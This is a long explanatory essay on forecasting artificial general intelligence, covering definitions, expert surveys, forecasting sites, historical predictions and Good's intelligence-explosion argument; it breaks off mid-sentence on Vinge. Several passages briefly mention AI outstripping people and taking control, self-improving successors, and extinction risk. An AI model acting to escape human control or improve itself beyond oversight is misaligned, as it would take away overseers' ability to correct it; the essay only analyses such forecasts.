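# Forecasting artificial general intelligence: speculation, science fiction and evidence

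## Forecasting a machine that does not yet exist

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do most intellectual work at or above human level. AGI forecasting means estimating when such a system will arrive and what will follow. Researchers have made these estimates since AI research began in the 1950s, and governments, companies and investors now plan around them. The predicted dates range from the next year or two to well into the next century, and some critics regard all such forecasting as science fiction.

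AGI forecasts cannot be checked the way weather forecasts can. A meteorologist who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow can draw on thousands of similar earlier days, and learns within a day whether it rained. After a few hundred such forecasts, anybody can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, that AGI would be a one-time event and has not occurred, so no forecaster has a record of predicting it. Forecasters with a good record on precise, short-term questions, such as whether a model will score above 90% on a certain test by December, may not do as well on a vague question about the 2040s.

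AGI also differs from rain in that the forecast can affect the outcome. Optimistic forecasts draw money and talent into AI, and pessimistic ones may drive them away. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law as a precedent. It began as an observation that the number of transistors on a chip grows exponentially, and the chip industry adopted it as a schedule and worked to meet it.

### How the definition moves the date

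OpenAI's charter describes AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work". The RAND report uses a similar definition and lists many others. One defines AGI as a system that matches the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Another defines it as a system with the abilities of a well-educated adult across ten areas of mental performance, and GPT-5 scored 57% on this scale. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term specifies the effect on society but not what the machine can do.

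Surveys of AI researchers mostly use two other terms, both defined in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Their combined forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047 for HLMI but not until 2116 for full automation, although the dates ought to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

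Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the gap. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The labour question came after a run of questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have changed how people thought about it. Some respondents may also have pictured machines taking over the jobs, despite being instructed not to. The RAND report, which language models largely drafted and people edited, makes this mistake in its summary, which describes full automation as requiring economic deployment even though the survey's wording rules that out. It also uses an older survey's definition of HLMI, the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, which is much less demanding than the ability to do every task.

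The same thing happens on Metaculus, a website that scores users' forecasts for accuracy. In late October 2026, its users' median date was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one. The "general" system has to pass a harder test, which includes having a robot assemble an intricate model car.

By some definitions, AGI already exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* recalls that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already argued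 in 2023 that language models were general enough to count. Two months after Huang's remark, One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" there.

No machine does every task better and more cheaply than a person, so HLMI is still a forecast. Under looser definitions of AGI, much of the dispute over whether it has arrived is about what the term means. It is therefore fairest to judge forecasters by the definition they used at the time.

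### Capability, use and social change

Two people who agree on a definition can still be forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three such events. The first system with the capability comes into existence, probably inside the company that built it. Later, people use it in ordinary products and workplaces. Later still, its effects begin to appear in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states.

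The gaps between these stages can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a factory around one. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work before 2045 may both be right.

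### What forecasts rest on

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, divide forecasting methods into statistical ones and ones that rely on human judgement, with scenario-writing off to one side. For AGI a slightly finer division is useful:

- Expert judgement: somebody asks AI researchers, or people with a proven record of forecasting, for their dates and combines the answers.
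- Argument from first principles: the forecaster reasons from the nature of goals and intelligence to how a very capable machine would behave, often without giving any date.
- Models of computing power: the forecaster estimates how much computation a human-level system would need, and then when somebody will be able to afford it.
- Extrapolated trends: the forecaster takes a measured series, such as the scores of successive AI systems on a test, and extends the line.
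- Scenarios: the author writes out one course of events in detail, often year by year or month by month.

Many forecasts combine methods. A scenario may take its dates from a trend, and an expert answering a survey may have a computing model in mind.

Extrapolation has at least one clear success. In the first edition of their AI textbook, published in 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. It helped that chess ratings measure what they were forecasting. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed in 2020 that no metric existed for progress toward HLMI. There are far more tests of AI now, but there is none on which everyone would accept a top score as AGI. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, in one set-up, on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar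 game-like environments, but the organisation behind the test warns against treating a full score as proof of AGI.

### Dates as probabilities

A careful forecaster does not pick a year. She spreads 100% of probability over all the years in which AGI might arrive, and keeps some back for the possibility that it never does. Suppose that one such forecaster, writing at the start of 2026, settles on these invented numbers:

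| Arrival of AGI | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 13% | 36% |
| 2029 | 10% | 46% |
| 2030 | 8% | 54% |
| 2031 to 2035 (4% a year) | 20% | 74% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 14% | 88% |
| After 2050, or never | 12% | 100% |

Her most likely year for the arrival of AGI, the mode, is 2027. Her median, the date by which she thinks arrival is 50% likely, falls in 2030. She puts the chance that 2027 ends without AGI at 77%, so a newspaper report that she "expects AGI in 2027" would be misleading, even though 2027 is her mode.

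Now let 2027 end without AGI, and let her learn nothing else. She strikes out the first two rows and scales up the rest so that they again add to 100%. Her most likely year becomes 2028 and her median moves to 2032. From outside this looks like a prophet postponing the date, although her view of how AI develops has not changed at all. (A forecaster who really is making excuses would produce the same pattern, so the shift alone settles nothing.)

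Real forecasts have the same lopsided shape, with a long tail of late dates. In August 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032. A quarter of the probability lay before the end of November 2027, a quarter after December 2041, and 1.4% after 2199.

People who repeat a forecast also tend to leave out its conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert date of 2050 for a demanding version of AGI. That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so the overall chance of arrival by 2050 is roughly 40% (half of 80%). On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065, or about 60% overall. The unconditional 50% date therefore lies somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This estimate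 is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but 2050 is too early as a summary of the experts' answers.

### What it takes to resolve a forecast

A forecast resolves when the outcome is known and someone can mark it right or wrong. This requires a definite event, a deadline, and a way to settle disputes.

An early version of the easier Metaculus question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, shows how much work this takes. To qualify, one unified system had to pass four tests. It had to converse well enough to win a particular prize for passing as human, and score at least 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to in sentences that require common sense. It also had to beat three quarters of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. Finally, it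 had to learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. A demonstration or a credible statement by the developers would settle the question. If people disagreed, the question's author and two AI experts would vote.

These four criteria can be checked, but a system could meet them all and be of little use in an office. Sarma and colleagues suspect that such criteria tend to make the dates on forecasting sites too early compared with surveys, because a target narrow enough to check is usually easier to hit. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a broader definition. In every mainly non-physical occupation, its AGI must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves if more than half of the institute's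 panel agree that such a system exists. This definition is nearer to what most people mean by AGI, but it makes the result depend on a vote.

### The charge of science fiction

The critics have some history on their side. Vernor Vinge, who in 1983 published the first statement that a technological "singularity" was inevitable, was both a computer scientist and a science fiction author (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). But people who call a forecast science fiction may be making any of three complaints, and answering one doesn't necessarily answer the others.

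One complaint about AGI forecasts is that nobody can test them. If AGI has no fixed definition and the predicted date is decades away, the forecaster can never be proved wrong. Vinge's 1983 argument is open to this complaint because he held that the technical route to the singularity could not yet be predicted and did not matter, which leaves readers no intermediate predictions to check. Forecasters can answer the complaint by fixing a definition and a deadline, and preferably also by making smaller predictions that can be checked sooner.

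A forecast may also borrow its plot from fiction. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, lists reasons to distrust that source. Fiction writers have to entertain, which favours extremes. They tend to give AI a body, usually a robot's, because an algorithm is hard to film. And hardly anybody holds them to account if the future turns out differently. Someone who has seen many machine uprisings on screen may find one easy to believe in, regardless of how likely it is.

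The remaining complaint is that adding detail to a scenario tends to make it more convincing but less likely to be true as a whole. Named months and exact sums of money make a story look researched, but if it has ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before it, the whole sequence has about a 35% chance. Scenario writers often reply that they never meant every step literally, which is reasonable if they say which steps the conclusion needs.

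Defenders of forecasting answer the complaint about borrowed plots by saying that an idea's appearance in fiction does not make it false. Sarma and colleagues argue that science fiction has some predictive value, noting that novelists explored cyberspace and ubiquitous social media before either existed. Their examples are all successes, but Musser opens with two failures. The murderous computer HAL 9000 was supposed to go into operation in January 1992, and Skynet of the *Terminator* films was supposed to become intelligent in August 1997. Without a count of hits and misses, a prediction's appearance in a novel is very little evidence for or against it.

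The other reply is that refusing to forecast amounts to forecasting that little will change. A government that makes no plans for AGI, or a student who chooses a forty-year career as though AI will stay as it is, is making an unstated forecast. This seems right, but it shows only that everyone has to guess, and it doesn't support any particular date. Fisher and Severini find that believers and sceptics alike rely on assumptions about history and technological change that technical expertise cannot settle, and they place a heavy burden of argument on those who call an AI transformation inevitable. Anyone who predicts a specific year also needs a strong argument for it.

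### Four questions for any forecast

Calling a forecast "science fiction" or "data-driven" does not tell a reader which parts of it to trust. Four questions do better, and they apply equally to forecasts of fast change and of slow:

1. What does the forecaster predict, and by when?
2. What did anyone measure?
3. What is the linking assumption, the unmeasured claim that carries the measurements to the prediction?
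4. What has happened since?

A prediction by the American historian Henry Adams shows how much can depend on the linking assumption. In the 1900s, he predicted that technological progress would come to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He based his prediction on the rate at which coal extraction doubled. According to Fisher and Severini, his linking assumption was that the same law of acceleration governed technology in general and eventually human thought. Progress was fast but still finite when 2025 ended. Russell and Norvig also extended a curve, but they had to assume only that chess programs would keep improving at the pace of the previous thirty years.

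## Expert opinion on human-level AI, 1955 to 2026

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a two-month, ten-man study of what they called "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The problems they planned to study included getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these by the end of the summer of 1956.

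The proposal gives no date for human-level AI, but its four proposers plainly thought the main problems were within reach. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, argue that this was reasonable in 1955. Shannon had founded information theory, Rochester had designed IBM's first mass-produced general-purpose computer, and all four knew from experience what computers could and couldn't do. Computers were already doing calculations that skilled people had been employed to do, so it was natural to suppose they could soon do something as ordinary as follow a conversation. Researchers later learned that tasks people find easy are often harder for computers than tasks people find difficult, a pattern they call Moravec's paradox. One warning sign at the time was the small memory of Rochester's computer, the IBM 701. It held 73,728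 bits, or about nine kilobytes, so anyone who expected intelligence from a machine like it had to assume that most of the brain's activity was unnecessary.

In 2014 Armstrong and his co-authors judged that nobody had completed any of the tasks on the list. Now, about seventy years after the Dartmouth summer, machines hold conversations and solve research problems. They learned to do this by training on huge amounts of text, and nobody ever wrote the precise description of language that the conjecture called for.

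### Simon, Minsky and Dreyfus

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell came to Dartmouth with a working program, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in elementary logic. In a 1957 lecture, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he made the much bolder forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985, companies were buying "expert systems", programs that applied hand-written rules to one narrow job, such as working out which parts a computer order needed.

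Minsky predicted in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. He too could cite working programs, since his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had written software that solved calculus problems, geometric analogies and algebra word problems.

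Simon and Minsky had seen programs succeed on small, well-defined problems, and they assumed that similar methods would work for everything else people do. Those methods mostly failed, because the number of possibilities a program had to search grew explosively as problems became larger and less tidy.

In *Alchemy and AI*, a paper written for RAND in 1965, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, predicted that the optimism of the time would end in disappointment. He had seen a repeating pattern in the field of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. His reasons were that people use context to resolve ambiguous sentences and recognise objects by processes they are not conscious of, and he doubted that computers could do either. Armstrong and colleagues call these predictions astoundingly prescient. But Dreyfus also suggested that computers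 might be near a limit to what they could do, and that nothing could be done at that time directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought researchers would eventually have to consider non-digital machines. Language models now cope well with ambiguity and context, and they run on digital computers.

Dreyfus was right about the next few decades, though not about the limit. Armstrong and colleagues find it uncomfortable that anyone judging by credentials in 1965 would have wrongly sided with the insiders. They say the computer scientists of the time should have given Dreyfus some chance of being right and watched whether the cycle he described continued. They do not recommend trusting outsiders over insiders, since most outside predictions also fail.

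### Ninety-five dated predictions

A few famous forecasts are a poor sample because people remember the ones that failed spectacularly. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter found by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI's arrival.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median date from a group of experts. Some forecasters had dated something a little below human level or well above it, and he left those dates unchanged because there were about as many of each kind. He also had to interpret loose phrases. "Within forty years" means forty years ahead if it is a deadline and twenty if it is a range, so one reader's judgement can move a date by twenty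 years.

The resulting dates vary widely. Gaps of fifty years between predictions are common, and the standard deviation is about 26 years even without the seven dates beyond 2100. Thirty-four of the 95 predictions cluster between 16 and 25 years after they were made, which gives some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. A date that close makes the work seem important, but nobody will check it during the forecaster's career. Still, nearly two thirds of the predictions fall outside the cluster, and Armstrong and Sotala describe the evidence for it among experts as weak. They also tested the suggestion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 forecasters named a date within five years of their own expected death.

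Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and they cluster in the same way as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala take this as a sign that recent forecasts may suffer from the same errors. The inference is weaker than it seems, because if forecasters in every decade tend to say "twenty years", the forecasts from 1965 will have failed by 2012 and those from 2005 will still be open, whatever the truth about AI. A forecast of "twenty years" made in 2010 pointed to 2030, which is close to Metaculus users' current median for the harder of the site's two AGI questions.

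The paper's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, rests on a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, explained it in 2016 in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. One column in the public spreadsheet records whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or a philosophical argument. Armstrong and Sotala had read it as recording whether the forecaster was an expert, which no column does. They agreed that this was an error, but people still repeat the comparison. The paper's findings of a wide spread and a cluster are unaffected, because neither depends on sorting forecasters by expertise.

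### When expert judgement can be trusted

There are also reasons to doubt experts' dates that don't depend on the spreadsheet. Psychologists have studied for decades which experts make good judgements, and Armstrong and Sotala draw on two well-known reviews, by James Shanteau and by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. The main result is that the quality of a judgement depends more on the task than on the expert. Experts do well when they quickly find out whether they were right, when similar cases recur often, and when they can break the problem into parts and judge each separately.

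An anaesthetist has all of these advantages. She sees within minutes what a dose has done, gives several a day, and can consider the patient's weight, age and heart separately. An AI researcher who predicts human-level AI in 2045 will wait decades to find out whether she was right, and will get only one result. There is also no agreed list of the parts that make up the problem. Predicting which experiment will work next month is a different skill, and the same researcher may be very good at it because she gets constant feedback.

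How far the problem can be broken into parts depends on what kind of work remains. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which is progress that follows from enough labour and money, from "insight", which needs an idea nobody has had. People forecast grind tolerably well. Even the forecast release dates of video games, which involve plenty of creative work, are usually not wildly wrong. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved for a century and a half, and they asked how anyone would predict when it would be proved. A forecast that AI will arrive in the year computers match the brain's speed treats AI as pure grind, and Armstrong and Sotala complain that forecasters often give no argument for this assumption.

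Researchers still disagree about whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. In early October 2026, the website Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. About 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

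Experts can improve their forecasts by basing them on an explicit model, or by making smaller predictions that they can check along the way. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did both. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) extended trends in computing power and made many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split these into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them, allowing two extra years for the predictions to come true. About 42% of the volunteers' verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", which Armstrong and colleagues consider impressive for such specific claims made ten years ahead. Assessments that Kurzweil commissioned himself credited him with 102 out of 108 predictions on one count and 127 out of 147 on another. Because he marked his predictions generously once the results were in, Armstrong and colleagues advise paying more attention to his model than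 to his judgement.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

People who publish a date for AGI may not be typical of their field. Surveys avoid this problem by also asking people who would not have published one. The largest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run four times since 2016, each time under Grace.

In the first two rounds, the team wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 they added four more venues and tried to reach everyone who had published at any of the six the previous year. They found working addresses for 18,459 people, told them only vaguely what the survey was about, and offered each of them $50, after a trial had shown that payment raised the response rate a lot. Grace and colleagues received 2,778 replies, or 15%. The team ran the latest round in December 2024 and published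 it in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The response rate fell to 10%. The Hungarian business site Portfolio.hu reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that 2,052 of 19,874 people replied, and that 1,580 remained after the team removed people invited by mistake.

Half of the respondents receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half receive three intervals, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and give a probability for each. The team then fits a smooth curve to each person's three points.

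The curve is a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters and rises from zero today towards 100% in the distant future. If F₁(t) is the first person's fitted probability that AI will have reached the milestone within t years, F₂(t) the second person's, and so on up to n people, the combined forecast is the plain average:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which F reaches 50%, which is not the same as the middle respondent's date. Suppose five people put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 95%, 60%, 55%, 10% and 5%. The middle respondent's date falls before 2040, but the average chance is 45%, so the group's date falls after 2040. The curve also cannot represent an answer of "never", so the team entered it as 100 million years. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the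 curves and combining them both involve judgement calls.

The table gives the combined 50% dates for the survey's two measures of human-level AI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) concerns every task, and full automation of labour concerns every occupation.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI | Years ahead | Full automation of labour | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | about 2136 | about 75 years |
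| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 | 2164 | about 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

(The team first reported 2059 for the 2022 round, and got 2060 after improving the way they cleaned the data.)

The HLMI date hardly moved in the first six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The obvious explanation is the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The team had also widened the survey to more venues, but respondents from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the new sample probably doesn't explain the change. The date moved earlier, whereas it would have moved a year later with each passing year if researchers were only repeating "twenty years".

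Even so, the jump looks odd beside the rest of the survey. Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower tasks in both rounds, and the forecast dates for these moved only one year earlier on average, with 11 of them moving later. Most of these tasks were already expected in less than ten years, so their dates had less room to move, which may account for some of the difference.

The 2024 figures were about 21 months old when they were published, so the respondents had seen none of the models of 2025 and 2026. According to Portfolio.hu, the survey also probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the conferences where the team finds people to survey.

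The combined forecast from 2023 also put the chance of HLMI by 2027 at 10%, so its absence at the end of that year would be only weak evidence against the forecast.

### Every task, or every occupation

The gap in the last column of the table is a serious problem for anyone using these dates. If a job is just a bundle of tasks, full automation should arrive by the time HLMI does, or slightly later at most. But in every round, the researchers have put full automation more than half a century after HLMI.

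The team asked different randomly chosen groups about tasks and occupations, so respondents were mostly not contradicting themselves. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations. But random groups of this size from the same population should hold nearly the same views.

The last section gave some possible explanations, and Grace and colleagues add that "occupation" may bring physical work to mind more readily than "task" does. Before the labour question, respondents also answer a series of questions about particular jobs, including one that asks them to name an existing job that will be among the last to be automated. The most common answers in 2023 were computer and mathematical jobs, a category that includes the respondents' own. People who have just thought about the hardest jobs to automate may well give a later date than people asked about tasks in general. Nobody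 has shown how much of the gap each explanation accounts for, and the cause was still unclear after the 2024 round.

A smaller change in wording also has a large effect. In 2023, some people were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and their answers put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years ahead, around 2040. Others were given fixed years and asked for probabilities about the same event, defined the same way, and their answers put the 50% date 34 years ahead, around 2057. The team doesn't know which version is more accurate, so the published date of 2047 gives them equal weight. The 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in opinion between 2022 and 2023.

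These results suggest that researchers often don't have settled probabilities for human-level AI. Most probably work out an answer on the spot, starting from whatever the question brings to mind. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents described the social impact of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest, and an expert in image recognition, for example, may never have needed to estimate a date before the survey.

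The HLMI date can still be very steady when the wording stays the same, as it was between 2016 and 2022. The median probability that progress would become explosive after HLMI stayed at 20% for within two years and 80% for within thirty in three consecutive rounds. The fall from 2061 to 2042 on one unchanged question is therefore decent evidence that researchers have come to expect human-level AI sooner. It is much weaker evidence for 2042 itself, since the same population gave a date of 2098 when asked about the full automation of jobs. The date for full automation has also been less steady than the HLMI date, moving nearly thirty years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier by 2023.

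### The survey team's answer to its critics

Much of the published criticism, such as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, is about the survey's figures on human extinction. Several of the objections apply equally to its forecast dates, and Grace replies to them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

One objection is that the 15% response rate is low. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. Another recent survey of AI researchers, similar in size and method, had a 4% response rate. Some critics noticed that only a few hundred people had answered some questions and concluded that the rest had skipped them. Grace replies that the team shows most questions to a random fraction of the sample. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

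The more worrying possibility is that people with unusual views are more likely to reply. Grace accepts that researchers who work on AI safety are probably over-represented, but thinks there are too few of them to affect the results much. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. This was the one clear bias in the dates that the team measured, and it runs in the opposite direction from the one critics suspect, since a survey that everybody answered might have produced a slightly earlier date.

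These replies are convincing about who answered, but they don't address the problem of wording. Grace lists inconsistent and unreliable predictions first among the survey's weaknesses, and says there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable. She defends the survey by arguing that governments have to guess about AI whenever they decide to speed it up or regulate it, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. Averaging can also cancel out individual errors when they point in different directions, but an error caused by a question's wording pushes everyone who reads it the same way.

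### The 2026 panel and the laboratories

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a smaller group of computer scientists, economists and technologists every month and compares their answers with the public's (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute also polls superforecasters, people with a proven record in scored forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 it asked experts and superforecasters when AI would meet its demanding standard for AGI, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming arrival before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

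These dates are surprisingly late compared with those in the 2024 survey. The institute's definition excludes physical work, which HLMI includes, and is more lenient about cost and the share of tasks a machine must master. The panel was therefore forecasting a milestone that is easier in most respects, and it had seen another 16 months of rapid progress. Yet its experts gave a date eight years later than the conference authors did, and without the assumption about 2100 their date would be later still. The panel includes economists and others who don't build AI, which may explain part of the difference. The institute's detailed conditions may also give people more reasons for doubt, as the list of occupations seems to in the 2024 survey.

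Sarma and colleagues note that the panel's median expert expected AI to rank by 2040 as a "technology of the century". For 2030, *Introducing LEAP* gives an average chance of 23% for a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer, and 28% for one in which it remains a useful assistant. A reader objected that this summary misreports the question the panel answered, so it is safer not to rely on those two numbers.

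People at the leading laboratories name much earlier dates. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 at 60%. He based this partly on a comparison of how well Anthropic's models and human researchers make decisions about AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the models of 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and that Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Clark assumes that a model which keeps getting better at such decisions will soon be able to handle the whole job. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports that in September 2026 the head of one of Anthropic's safety research teams publicly put the chance that AI would kill everybody within a decade at more than 10%. Anyone who holds that view must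 also think it quite possible that extremely capable AI will exist by the mid-2030s.

Clark and the institute's panel are forecasting different events, so both could be right. A system might be able to design and train a better model while still being worse than a good lawyer or architect at much of their work. But researchers in laboratories and universities do disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from both groups in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the laboratory staff that AI would set off explosive growth in its own abilities. Twenty-five interviews can't establish how common each view is across the whole field, but the division is consistent with the public statements.

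There are several possible reasons for this. Laboratory staff work with models that outsiders haven't seen, which should make them better informed. They also have a financial and reputational stake in fast progress, and people who think AGI is near are more likely to take a job building it. The definition of AGI can also affect the forecast. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, which defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, 22% of the researchers thought it already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. These researchers were not mainly laboratory leaders, but their answers were far earlier than any in the Expert Survey.

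Some forecasts can now be checked, and the laboratories' have been the more accurate, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Todd has a stake in the argument, since he wrote in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, though he rates his own forecasts as too slow as well. His comparison is a good reason to discount the panel's caution about the next year or two. It is a much weaker guide to whether 2050 is too late, because forecasting the last job that machines learn to do is a different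 problem from forecasting the next model, and forecasters get regular feedback only on the next model.

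## The paperclip maximiser and arguments from first principles

Some of the best-known predictions about AI come from defining a very intelligent machine and reasoning about what it would do, without using surveys or measurements of AI systems. Much of the later discussion draws on three of these arguments: I. J. Good's intelligence explosion of 1965, Vernor Vinge's singularity essay of 1993 and Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser of 2003. People often conflate them, but they support different conclusions, and only Vinge tried to derive a date.

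### Good's intelligence explosion

Good was a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Turing had suggested in 1951 that once machines began to think they would soon outstrip people and eventually take control, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument goes like this:

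1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still.
4. Therefore the first ultraintelligent machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything else.

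Good added a proviso, which is that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's conclusion is less certain than his word "unquestionably" suggests. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10% better than itself. After 50 generations, the machines are more than 100 times as good as the first. But improvements might get harder to find, so that the first successor is 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on. The machines would then level off about 21% above the first. Both series are consistent with Good's premises. Only measurement can show which is closer to the truth, and researchers have begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

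Another difficulty, raised by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, is that a cleverer machine would still face problems whose answers are easy to check but take impossibly long to find. Most computer scientists believe that such problems exist (the conjecture that P ≠ NP). In a reply, Muehlhauser (2012) accepts the conjecture but denies that it makes an explosion less plausible, because a machine only has to improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, who can't solve those problems quickly either.

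Good also needed a reason to think that anyone would build the first ultraintelligent machine. In August 1962 B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that if people could build such a machine, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for double the cost, though he gave no evidence for that figure.

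Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He also expected large computers to run at a billion pulses a second by 1980, which was about twenty years too early. His guesses about design were much better. He expected a very large artificial neural network, working in parallel, that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement and be very good with language. Today's leading models fit this description well, although they don't use the tiny radio transmitters he thought might connect the artificial neurons. Good based these guesses on what he knew about brains and computers, so their success is not evidence for an intelligence explosion.

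### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge, who had written about the singularity in 1983, returned to it ten years later at a symposium that NASA sponsored. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. His main line of reasoning was:

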